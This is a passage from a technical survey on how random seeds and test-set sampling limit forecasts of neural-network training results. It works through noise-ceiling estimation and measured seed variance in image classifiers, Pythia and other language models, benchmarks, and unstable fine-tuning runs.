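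Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to drawing general conclusions from such cases. They argue that an outcome is hard to predict only relative to the available information, and that nobody can know how much future data and methods will add. This objection is strong where researchers have to infer the limit from the failures of existing forecasters. It is weaker for neural networks, because a researcher can repeat a training recipe from the same starting conditions, which is impossible with a childhood, and measure the spread in results without relying on any forecaster. Future methods might still help, as Yan and Rahal argue, because repeated runs cannot rule out a way to predict the result from the seed without doing the training.

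Ambiguity in an experiment's description limits prediction separately from training noise. It arises in the forecasting test by Jaffe and Sherburn, where a coding agent may write different correct programs for the same description. If *A* is the variance between the true means of those programs, someone who has read only the description has an expected squared error of at least A + σ². In the running example, if the true means have a standard deviation of 0.010 nats, the floor rises from 0.014 to 0.017 nats, even though training is no noisier.

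Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new training seeds, then calculated the expected error of an oracle that always predicts the true mean. The error was 0.211, where 1 is the average change between consecutive earlier scores in the same series of experiments. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out differences between programs. Some of the gap between this bound and real forecasters' error may come from ambiguity that no amount of skill could resolve.

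*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind can remove from uncertainty that only a richer kind of data can remove. A forecaster who has seen few past experiments can improve by studying more of them. But further descriptions would not reveal which program the agent is about to write; the forecaster would need to see the program itself.

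The test also adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance to divide this noise into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from the different answers a model may give to the same question. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and answers half of all possible true-or-false questions correctly, its score on a random selection of 100 has a standard deviation of 5 points from data noise alone.

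Whether this noise adds to the floor depends, again, on the target. If every run is scored on the same fixed test, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to a forecast of the next score. Randomly sampling the answers can add some, because the same trained model would get a slightly different score if tested again. If the target is the score on a new set of questions, both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers add uncertainty.

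*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separates the variation in loss caused by the seed from the variation caused by the choice of test texts. The researchers trained a model with 50 million weights five times and measured each loss on 204,800 text samples. The five losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027 nats. From the variation between individual samples, the researchers calculated that a new selection of texts would shift the average loss by about 0.00063 nats. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats for the seed (the 0.0027 is rounded). This correction is tiny, and it may still be too large. If all five models were tested on the same texts, an unusually hard selection would have raised all five losses together without adding to their spread.

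### Estimating the floor from repeats

To estimate the floor directly, a researcher runs several recipes a few times each, calculates the variance within each recipe and averages these variances to get an estimate of σ². The variance of the recipes' averages is slightly larger than *V* because an average of *n* runs still contains noise, so the researcher subtracts σ²/n from it to estimate *V*. These two estimates together give the noise ceiling.

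Another method uses only correlations. The researcher divides the runs of each recipe into two halves, averages each half, and measures the correlation *r* between the two sets of averages. This is the split-half agreement. It understates the reliability of the full data, since each half contains only half of the runs. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

In the running example with two runs per recipe, each half is a single run, so *r* is 0.80 and *R* is 0.89. The direct calculation, V / (V + σ²/2), gives the same *R*. *R* is the largest share of the variance in the two-run averages that a forecaster can explain, and its square root, 0.94, is the highest correlation a forecaster can reach. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, warn that researchers often mistake the reliability itself for the maximum correlation.

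Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, used the split-half method to find out how well anyone could predict which mathematics problems a model will improve on through further training, mostly reinforcement learning. Duan compared eight independent training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, published by different groups, on 249 problems that the original model rarely solved. The method gave a ceiling of 0.90 for the correlation between any prediction and the average gain over the eight runs.

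A single run was much harder to predict. Only 36% of the variance in its gains was shared across runs, which implies a maximum correlation of about 0.60 for a forecaster who knows only the shared part. Random sampling of answers accounted for another 7%. The remaining 57% was specific to the run, but not all of it is seed noise, because the groups used different data and algorithms. A forecaster who knows those details might predict some of it. Duan's ceiling therefore applies to forecasts based on the original model and the problem.

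Such a ceiling helps in judging a weak correlation. One of the best predictors available before training was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, which had a correlation of 0.45 with Duan's average gains. The ceiling on the same problems was 0.91, so this predictor captured 0.45²/0.91², or 24%, of the explainable variance. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the predictor rather than from noise.

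Both methods can put the ceiling too low or too high. Maier and colleagues analysed them for brain recordings, where each repeat is a recording of the response to the same images or film. If the repeats differ systematically, for example because they come from different people, both methods count some reproducible differences as noise and underestimate the ceiling. This error shrinks as the number of repeats grows. When the signal is weak and the recordings are short, the ceiling may come out too high, because random errors sometimes make the estimated signal variance negative, and analysts replace those values with zero but keep the ones that are too high by chance.

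The main difficulty with training runs is that researchers usually have very few repeats. The table shows how far the true standard deviation σ may lie from the measured value *s* for a single recipe, assuming the results follow a bell curve.

| Runs | 95% range for the true σ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times *s* |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times *s* |
| 9 | 0.68 to 1.9 times *s* |

With three runs, *s* is also 11% too low on average. Thomas's five runs are compatible with a σ anywhere between 0.008 and 0.040 nats. If *V* has the same value as in the example, the ceiling on explained variance could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.92. Thomas therefore can't tell from these five runs whether a forecaster who explains 30% of the variance is close to the ceiling or only a third of the way there.

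Pooling runs from several recipes gives a more precise estimate of the noise. Jaffe and Sherburn's repeats included six experiments of nine runs for each task. If the experiments within a task are equally noisy, the true σ should lie between 0.83 and 1.25 times the pooled estimate. That assumption can fail when a change to the recipe makes training less stable. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* relies on a similar assumption. It ran 15 modified agent setups only once each and judged them by the noise of the unmodified agents, though it repeated nine others as a check.

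### If only the true mean matters

A sceptic might say that predicting single runs is the wrong target, because researchers want to know which recipe is better, and luck doesn't affect that. The noise floor for predicting a recipe's true mean is zero, so on this view noise would not limit any forecast worth making.

For choosing between recipes, this is largely correct. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that measures of uncertainty should follow from the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. A researcher who wants the recipe with the best average result would always choose correctly if they knew the true means. If two recipes' true means differ by σ, the standard deviation between runs, training each once and picking the better result would lead to the wrong choice 24% of the time.

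Nobody can observe the true mean μ, however, so evaluators have to check forecasts against an average of *n* runs, which is itself noisy. Even a perfect forecast of μ will appear to be wrong by about σ/√n, which is 0.006 nats for five runs of Thomas's baseline. An evaluator who ignores this will mistake noise in the average for forecasting error.

The objection fails for the model that a company deploys. Repeating a leading system's training at full scale is hard to afford, and users get one model rather than the average of the models the recipe could have produced. Suppose that one run in ten of some recipe yields a model that fails a safety requirement. A forecaster who knows this probability exactly still cannot tell whether the next model will fail. The lowest expected Brier score is 0.09, and no knowledge of the recipe can reduce it. Testing the finished model can show whether it fails,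 but only on properties that someone thinks to test, and only after the company has paid for the training.

When there will be only one run, the choice of recipe can depend on the spread between runs as well as the true mean. Suppose a project needs a loss of 3.66 nats or less. A recipe with a true mean of 3.650 and a σ of 0.014 meets this target in 76% of runs, while one with a slightly worse true mean of 3.653 but a σ of only 0.005 meets it in 92%. A forecaster who reported only the true means would recommend the recipe that is more likely to fail.

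## Measured spread in pretraining, and how much of it comes from the test

Runs of the same recipe usually get different scores, but this does not prove that some of the trained models are better than others. A test has a limited number of questions, and a model may be lucky with those questions. In small image classifiers that train for a long time, almost all of the spread in accuracy comes from this luck. In language models, most of the spread in loss reflects real differences between the models, while the spread in benchmark scores reflects both real differences and luck. There is almost no public evidence on the spread in the most expensive training runs.

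### Lucky seeds

Picard tested 10,000 seeds and gave an early warning that chance can look like progress. The best and worst seeds were 1.82 points apart, a gap that ordinary variation is enough to explain. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve typically lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which is 1.77 points for Picard's networks. Picard nevertheless counted the best and worst seeds as "black swans", meaning seeds with radically different results.

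In a larger test, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the gaps between best and worst were 0.37 to 0.46 points. Fifty draws from a bell curve typically span about 4.5 standard deviations, so these gaps are unremarkable too. These figures probably understate the spread of full training runs, since each network's 50 runs started from the same weights except in the last layer.

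Picard also worried that the field searches for lucky seeds without intending to. Major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. Most teams try many small changes before they submit, and reviewers prefer high scores.

Picard also trained 500 networks for longer. Their accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, but the spread between seeds did not narrow. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but this does not follow, because a fixed set of test images can favor some networks by chance, and longer training need not change that.

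### Does the luck carry over to new images?

Jordan tested this with a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, training it with 60,000 seeds at each of several training lengths, and then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

After 64 epochs, a network's score on the first half of the test set barely predicted its score on the second. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, these networks had led by about 0.27 points on the first half, so less than a tenth of their lead carried over. After only 4 epochs, a network that did well on one half usually did well on the other.

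The lead disappears because a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and the measured share was 21.83%.

Independence makes it possible to calculate the spread. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image *i*. The variance of the error rate on *n* images is then

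(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image adds nothing to this sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the most if half of the runs get it right. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. A run would have the same standard deviation as the formula gives if it had an independent 50% chance of getting each of about 840 of the 10,000 images right and its answers to the rest never changed.

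The small excess over the formula can be used to estimate how much the networks really differ. Jordan calculated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Tuning the seed like any other setting, as Bethard advises, would therefore select a network hardly better than the others on new images.

Jordan also found a way to predict the test-related spread without repeating any runs. It relies on the fact that collections of trained networks are approximately calibrated, which means that among the images that 30% of the networks call a cat, about 30% are cats. Suppose there are two classes, and a share *q* of the networks assigns an image to class A.

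1. With probability *q*, the image really belongs to A, and a share 1 − q of the networks is wrong.
2. With probability 1 − q, it belongs to the other class, and a share *q* is wrong.
3. The average error rate for such images is therefore 2q(1 − q).
4. In both cases, the term εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) equals q(1 − q), which is half of that error rate.

For a classifier with overall error rate *e* on *n* test images, the variance of the test score is then about *e*/(2*n*). With 5% errors on 10,000 images, the standard deviation should be 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula explained 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks. For more than two classes, the same reasoning gives only a lower bound on the variance.

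A forecaster predicting the next run's score on the standard CIFAR-10 test still faces an error floor of 0.149 points, because nobody knows in advance which of the contested images that run will get right. The floor drops to 0.033 points if the target is accuracy on unlimited new images. A larger test would bring the 0.149 figure closer to 0.033.

### Where Jordan's result stops

The networks trained for 4 epochs differed in real quality. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, while independent errors would have produced only 0.22. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that the variance in real quality rose fivefold.

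Another exception occurs when the test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Among 50 such networks, two will typically differ by more than a point in their accuracy on sketches. Jordan could not explain why changing the kind of image has this effect. Some unstable fine-tuning recipes also produce models that really differ in quality.

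### Language-model loss

These exceptions matter for language models because most pretraining passes over the data about once, so in this respect it is more like Jordan's short runs than the long ones. The 50-million-weight models in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* allow a comparison.

| Training | Standard deviation across runs | Part due to the finite test | Share of variance due to the test |
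|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.22 points | 15% |
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.145 points | 95% |
| Language model, 50 million weights | 0.0027 nats | 0.00063 nats | 5% |

Nearly all of the spread in the language model's loss is therefore real, because some seeds produced models that predict new text slightly better than others. The test adds little to the spread because it averages the loss over 838 million tokens, which cancels most of the chance variation.

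The figure of 0.0027 nats applies to the best combination of learning rate and batch size. With higher learning rates or smaller batches, the noise was up to three times as large. Measuring seed noise on a well-tuned baseline may therefore underestimate the noise for a competing model trained with such settings.

Even noise of this size can change which settings look best. The OpenEuroLLM researchers searched for the best settings with four different seeds. The best learning rate was the same every time, but the best batch size changed between 32 and 64. When they instead fitted a smooth curve to the losses of all the settings they had tried and took its lowest point, the standard deviation of the best batch size fell from 18.5 to 6.6. The fit combines information from many single runs, so it removes some of the noise without repeating any of them.

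### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks have far fewer questions than a loss test has tokens, so luck should matter more. Wang examined whether it accounts for all of the difference between language models trained with different seeds. The method compares two models question by question and comes close to the following calculation. Let *a* be the number of questions that only the first model got right and *b* the number that only the second got right. If neither model is better, each should win about half of these questions, and

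z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

should lie beyond ±1.96 for only 5% of pairs. Two models that disagree in this way on 300 questions would typically be about 17 questions apart. A lead of 60 would give a *z* of 3.5, which is very unlikely to be luck.

On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts, more pairs of seeds differed significantly than expected by chance. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, fewer did than expected. Both results need caution because the pairs share runs. The shortfall on HellaSwag may be an accident, since one typical run makes every pair it belongs to less likely to differ significantly. A single unusual run could have caused much of the excess on Natural Questions.

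Wang also explains why the training seed can have a larger effect than the random sampling of answers. A model samples each answer separately, so luck on one question doesn't affect the next. The training seed affects every answer through the weights, so it can make a model better or worse on many questions at once.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence of such shared changes. It measured how scores fluctuate between checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. One benchmark, AutoBencher, has more than 30,000 machine-written questions. If the answers varied independently, the standard deviation of its score would be at most √(0.25/30,000), or 0.29 percentage points. For a model with 13 billion weights that scored about 50%, the measured standard deviation was roughly 0.65 points, so many answers must have changed together.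 Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove this noise. A selection of 300 questions from another benchmark, ARC Easy, gave a steadier score than all of AutoBencher.

### Fifty runs of one model family

The most detailed public evidence on repeated pretraining comes from Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI built for studying training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added nine new runs to the existing one for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the 45 new runs used new initial weights and a new data order. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and the researchers published about 7,000 checkpoints.

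Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed. Models of every size began to do better than random guessing after about 1,000 steps, and most of the learning took place by step 100,000. Final benchmark accuracies were generally close across seeds.

As with the image classifiers, models with similar total scores made many different errors. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models' answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. At the end of training, κ between seeds was around 0.5. On four-option questions with a chance agreement of 25%, this would mean that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

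But the Pythia scores also show signs of real differences in quality. For each size, the researchers rescaled the accuracies on four benchmarks so that each had a variance of 1 across the ten seeds, and then averaged the four. If luck on the four benchmarks were unrelated, this average would have a variance of 0.25. If the same seeds were equally lucky on all of them, it would be 1. With an average correlation *r* between benchmarks, it is

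(1 + 3r) / 4

The reported variances for the four smaller sizes were between 0.58 and 0.84, which corresponds to correlations between 0.4 and 0.8. A seed that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, which independent errors can't explain. Ten seeds are few for estimating a correlation, but the correlation was positive at all four sizes.

At the largest size, the variance was 0.98, mainly because of two bad runs. The researchers looked for runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of the four benchmarks, and found only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. This is not strong evidence by itself, because about five of the 200 scores would lie that far out by chance. It is more convincing that these were also the only two runs whose training loss suddenly spiked, though seed 4 was much worse than seed 3.

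The researchers then checked whether they could detect such trouble early from the weights. They described each checkpoint with statistics such as the overall size and variance of the weights, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs went through the states in order. The two bad runs fell back to earlier states, and they began to deviate long before their benchmark scores dropped.

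This is of limited use so far for forecasting how lucky a run will be. A regression based on how long each run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final performance at the largest size, where one very bad run dominates. At the smaller sizes it explained between 3% and 75%, and a regression with so many variables and only ten runs would explain about 44% of the variation in pure noise. Reliable prediction also required training for at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run.

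### Why loss is steadier than accuracy

When a test is scored by accuracy, a small change in probability can gain or lose a whole question. Suppose one run gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 51%, and another run gives it 49%. The loss on this question rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 nats, but the answer changes from right to wrong. If 200 questions on a 1,000-question test are this close and change independently, they give the score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

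Points and nats are different units, so the two kinds of noise can't be compared directly. Heineman and colleagues instead compared each with the differences a researcher wants to detect. They took 25 models with a billion weights each, every one trained on a different dataset. The signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a run. They divided both by the average score. To measure loss on a benchmark, they used the probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

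The table also shows how often models with 150 million weights ranked two datasets in the same order as the billion-weight models. Random guessing would agree with the larger models half the time.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, loss | Same ranking, usual score | Same ranking, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
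| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 50% | 75% |

Using loss instead of accuracy improves the signal-to-noise ratio most in mathematics and programming. Small models solve almost none of these problems, so their accuracies differ mainly by luck. The loss can still show whether one model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than another does. On a few benchmarks, including WinoGrande, the loss has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than accuracy.

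A steadier measure is not always more useful. Loss improved the rankings for 90% of benchmarks, but it reduced the prediction error for only 73% when Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the results of a 13-billion-weight model. On SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error rose from 7.6% with the usual score to 27.8% with loss. Users also care whether an answer is right, which the loss on a prewritten answer measures only indirectly.

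### Why averages are usually steadier than single tasks

If *k* benchmarks have independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√k. Combining nine benchmarks would cut the noise to a third. In practice the gain is smaller when a lucky run does well on all of them. With a correlation of *r* between benchmarks, the variance of the average is

σ² (1/k + (1 − 1/k) r)

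The variance of the average never falls below *r*σ², however many benchmarks are added. With *r* = 0.5, an average of nine still has 75% of the standard deviation of a single benchmark. The *r*σ² comes from real differences in quality between runs, which only more runs can average out. The benchmark averages in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, but three runs are too few to show how much of that comes from such differences.

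An average can also be noisier than its steadiest parts. Suppose nine benchmarks each have independent noise of 0.3 points and a tenth has 3 points. The average of all ten has noise of 0.31 points, slightly more than each of the nine steady benchmarks alone. Heineman and colleagues found several such cases. For their 13-billion-weight model, the noise was 0.2% of the score on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, and 0.6% for the average of all tasks. They therefore recommend using a single steady benchmark in some cases, provided it represents the ability in question.

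Some of their figures overstate the noise. For a 7-billion-weight model, the noise in the average of 19 knowledge benchmarks was 4.9% of the score, although it was no more than 2.5% for any of the 18 they list separately. A single faulty checkpoint probably caused this. When the researchers estimated the noise from only five of the 30 checkpoints, the result was acceptable in 83% of random selections, which matches the probability that a random five leave out one particular checkpoint.

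### Checkpoints as a substitute for repeats

Measuring noise between checkpoints requires only one run. In one of Heineman and colleagues' billion-weight models, ARC Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints, so a run's final score depends partly on when training happens to stop.

To test whether measuring checkpoint noise can replace repeated runs, researchers trained 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in their data order. The runs took 23,000 GPU-hours. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more noise from the other two sources. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

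These figures show that checkpoints can identify the noisy benchmarks, but not that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between runs. Late checkpoints of one run share almost their whole history, so a run that turned out worse than average will usually look worse at all of them. For example, someone who had only seed 4, one of the two bad Pythia runs, could have measured its late fluctuations without learning how far it lay below the other nine.

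Checkpoint noise still limits, in practice, how accurately a final score can be forecast. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-weight model from smaller models and found larger errors on noisier benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.65 across 30 tasks. They argue that an error smaller than the checkpoint noise can only be luck. This is right for a single forecast, because even a perfect estimate of the average score would usually miss the final checkpoint's score by about that much.

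### Does the spread shrink with scale?

The available measurements of loss do not show that larger models vary less from run to run. The smallest model, OpenEuroLLM's with 50 million weights, had the least noise, at 0.0027 nats. The noise was 0.014 nats for Thomas's model with 163 million weights and 0.0082 nats for the 300-million-weight model in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. But these recipes differ in much more than size. The OpenEuroLLM model trained on about 120 tokens per weight, and Thomas's on only 20. Since poor settings alone can triple the noise, these three figures don't isolate the effect of size.

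The Pythia runs are better suited to the question because they share one recipe design, but they cover only small models. The only two runs with obvious trouble were at the largest of the five sizes. With ten runs per size, this doesn't prove that larger models are less stable, but it is evidence against a simple rule that noise fades as models grow.

OpenEuroLLM gives indirect evidence about a somewhat larger model, with 1.7 billion weights. A scaling law fitted to smaller models predicted its losses with a root-mean-square error of 0.0056 nats, which would be surprising if seed noise at that size were many times larger than that. But the experiments normally used the same seed throughout, which could have made all of the larger model's losses unusually low or unusually high.

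For even larger models, the best evidence in these studies is checkpoint noise. The table shows Heineman and colleagues' measurements of this noise for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, as a percentage of each model's score.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TriviaQA | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
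| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

The noise falls sharply between the first two sizes and then often levels off. Part of the decline in mathematics and programming comes from dividing the noise by the score, which rises with model size. On a test of 500 questions with independent errors, a model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, or 13% of its score. At 80%, the standard deviation would rise to 1.8 points but fall to 2.2% of the score.

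Lower noise would not necessarily make it easier to tell recipes apart, because the differences between models may shrink too. On HellaSwag, the largest gap between models trained with similar amounts of compute fell from 18% of the average score at the smallest size to 2.8% at the largest, so the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 40 to 8. These models came from various developers, so the gaps do not measure the effect of any one change. But if *V*, the variance between recipes, falls faster than σ², the noise ceiling on explained variance also falls, even though each run is steadier.

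There is almost no public evidence on seed noise in frontier systems. The largest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten models with 7 billion weights, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 on 210 billion tokens each. Their checkpoints are not public. These models are much smaller than the largest OLMo 2 model, for which Heineman and colleagues had one run. Developers of leading systems have little reason to pay for the same training again just to measure σ. A forecaster who wants an error bar for a frontier run has to extrapolate from models that cost a tiny fraction as much, and results from small models so far conflict on whether the noise grows or shrinks with scale.

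## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and runs that either succeed or fail

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can produce much larger differences between runs than pretraining usually does. Part of this comes from small test sets, but some training recipes also succeed in one run and fail in another. The average score may then be far from the score of any single run, so a useful forecast has to include the probability of success.

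### Why a later stage can be noisier

Fine-tuning outcomes can vary between runs even though the runs start from the same pretrained weights, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far less sensitive to small disturbances than new ones. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples. Training may take only a few hundred steps, compared with 143,000 for each Pythia model, so a run that starts badly has little time to recover. The tests are also often small. AIME, an American mathematics competition used as a benchmark for reasoning, had 30 questions in 2024, so each question was worth 3.3 percentage points.

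Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because the model learns from answers it has produced itself. In a common method, the model answers each problem several times. The influence of answer *i* on the update depends on how its grade *r* compares with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If every answer is wrong, all these differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time and gets 16 attempts. The probability that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. If at least one succeeds, the update makes similar answers more likely. If this raises the success rate to 10%, the probability of at least one correct answer in the next 16 attempts rises from 56% to 81%. Early luck therefore affects what the model can learn from later, although an unlucky run may catch up when the problem is repeated.

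The extreme case is an action the model never tries. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a computer-operating agent to stop after placing an order. Before training, the agent did not stop in any of 15 recorded situations. Training with rewards alone failed to teach it to stop in all three runs, while training it to copy the right action worked in all three.

### When BERT failed to learn

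Researchers first studied this problem closely with BERT. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 340-million-weight version of BERT 2,100 times across four language tasks. Runs on the same task differed only in the order of the data and the 2,048 starting weights of a new final layer. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.28 points on a task with 67,000 training examples. It was between 6 and 10 points on the other three tasks, which had 2,500 to 8,600 examples, partly because some runs did no better than always giving the most common answer. On two of these three tasks, the distribution of scores had two separate peaks.

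As in pretraining, fixing one source of randomness reduced the variation between runs only slightly. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation fell from 6.9 points to 6.6 with fixed initial weights and to 6.7 with a fixed data order.

One set of initial weights, however, ranked among the top three on all four tasks. If rankings were unrelated across tasks, the chance of at least one set doing this would be about 1 in 200. Dodge and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the results, which weakens the evidence, but in short fine-tuning runs a seed's record on other tasks may still help a forecaster a little.

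Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that the failures many researchers had blamed on small datasets came from too few training steps. They cut three tasks to 1,000 training examples each. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed, but when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one of 75 runs failed.

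In failed runs, the gradient almost vanished in the lower layers, so those layers hardly changed. The training loss stayed near 0.69 nats, the loss from giving two answers equal probability. In a successful run on RTE, the gradients began to grow after about 70 of roughly 470 steps. A forecaster may therefore be able to tell early in a run whether it will fail, even if the exact final score remains uncertain.

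The original recipe also left out a correction that reduces updates in the first hundred steps to between 15% and 32% of their uncorrected size. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares 25 runs of each recipe.

| Task | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, changed | Mean, original | Mean, changed | Best run, original | Best run, changed |
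|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 4.5 | 2.7 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 3.9 | 0.8 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 25.6 | 1.8 | 45.6 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

On CoLA, the mean rose by 16.5 points but the best score by only 0.7, so the new recipe mainly prevented failures. If a share *p* of the runs succeeds and the two groups lie *g* points apart, with little spread inside each group, the standard deviation is

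g √(p(1 − p))

Nineteen runs at 60 and six at 0 would have a mean of 45.6 and a standard deviation of about 26, almost exactly what the original recipe produced. Its seed noise therefore came mostly from about a quarter of the runs failing.

A small standard deviation can be just as misleading. On RTE, the original recipe averaged less than the 53% that a model gets by always choosing the most common answer. Most runs probably failed, which kept the standard deviation to 4.5 points. After the repair it was 2.7 points, which may not reflect real differences between models, because independent errors on the 278 test questions could produce up to 2.8.

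### A fine-tuned model with 36 billion weights

Seed noise can also be large in current models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs, differing only in their seed, that taught a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had measured. It is also about twice the ±3.4-point margin of error they attribute to the limited number of test questions. If that is a 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 across the three runs.

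The low run fell behind mainly in logic, where it scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two. It failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. If the three subjects on the test count equally, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points that separate it from the first run. The researchers also describe a change of seed that cut the share of true statements a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model had shifted towards answering "unknown", while its results on the other kinds of statement stayed the same. A small change in when a model chooses one answer over another can therefore change a benchmark score substantially.

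The researchers suspect that roughly one run in three fails like this. One low run out of three is very weak evidence for that, since it is compatible with failure rates from 1% to 91%. Other properties hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. The language and length of the reasoning would have been much easier to forecast than the score.

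### A gain that changes sign

Self-training is especially sensitive to chance because the model generates its own grades or examples. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, answer each training problem eight times. They took the most common answer as correct and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached it. For comparison, they also trained it on correct solutions from a stronger model. The table shows the change in accuracy for three seeds.

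| Source of the solutions | Test | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority vote | 175 mathematics problems | +4.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| The model's own majority vote | AIME 2025 and 2026 | +3.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| A stronger model | AIME 2025 and 2026 | +13.0 | +14.7 | +15.8 |

A researcher who had trained only with the first seed would have reported an improvement on both tests. Over three seeds, the average change is 0.1 points on the first test and 0.8 on AIME, so there is no good evidence that the method helps. The stronger model's solutions helped with every seed, so a single run would have been enough to show the benefit.

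Random sampling of answers cannot explain why training raised accuracy on AIME for two models and lowered it for a third. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem, and repeated tests of the untrained model gave accuracies between 17.5% and 18.0%. The three trained models scored 21.3%, 16.3% and 18.6%, a wider spread than sampling produced, so the differences came from training.

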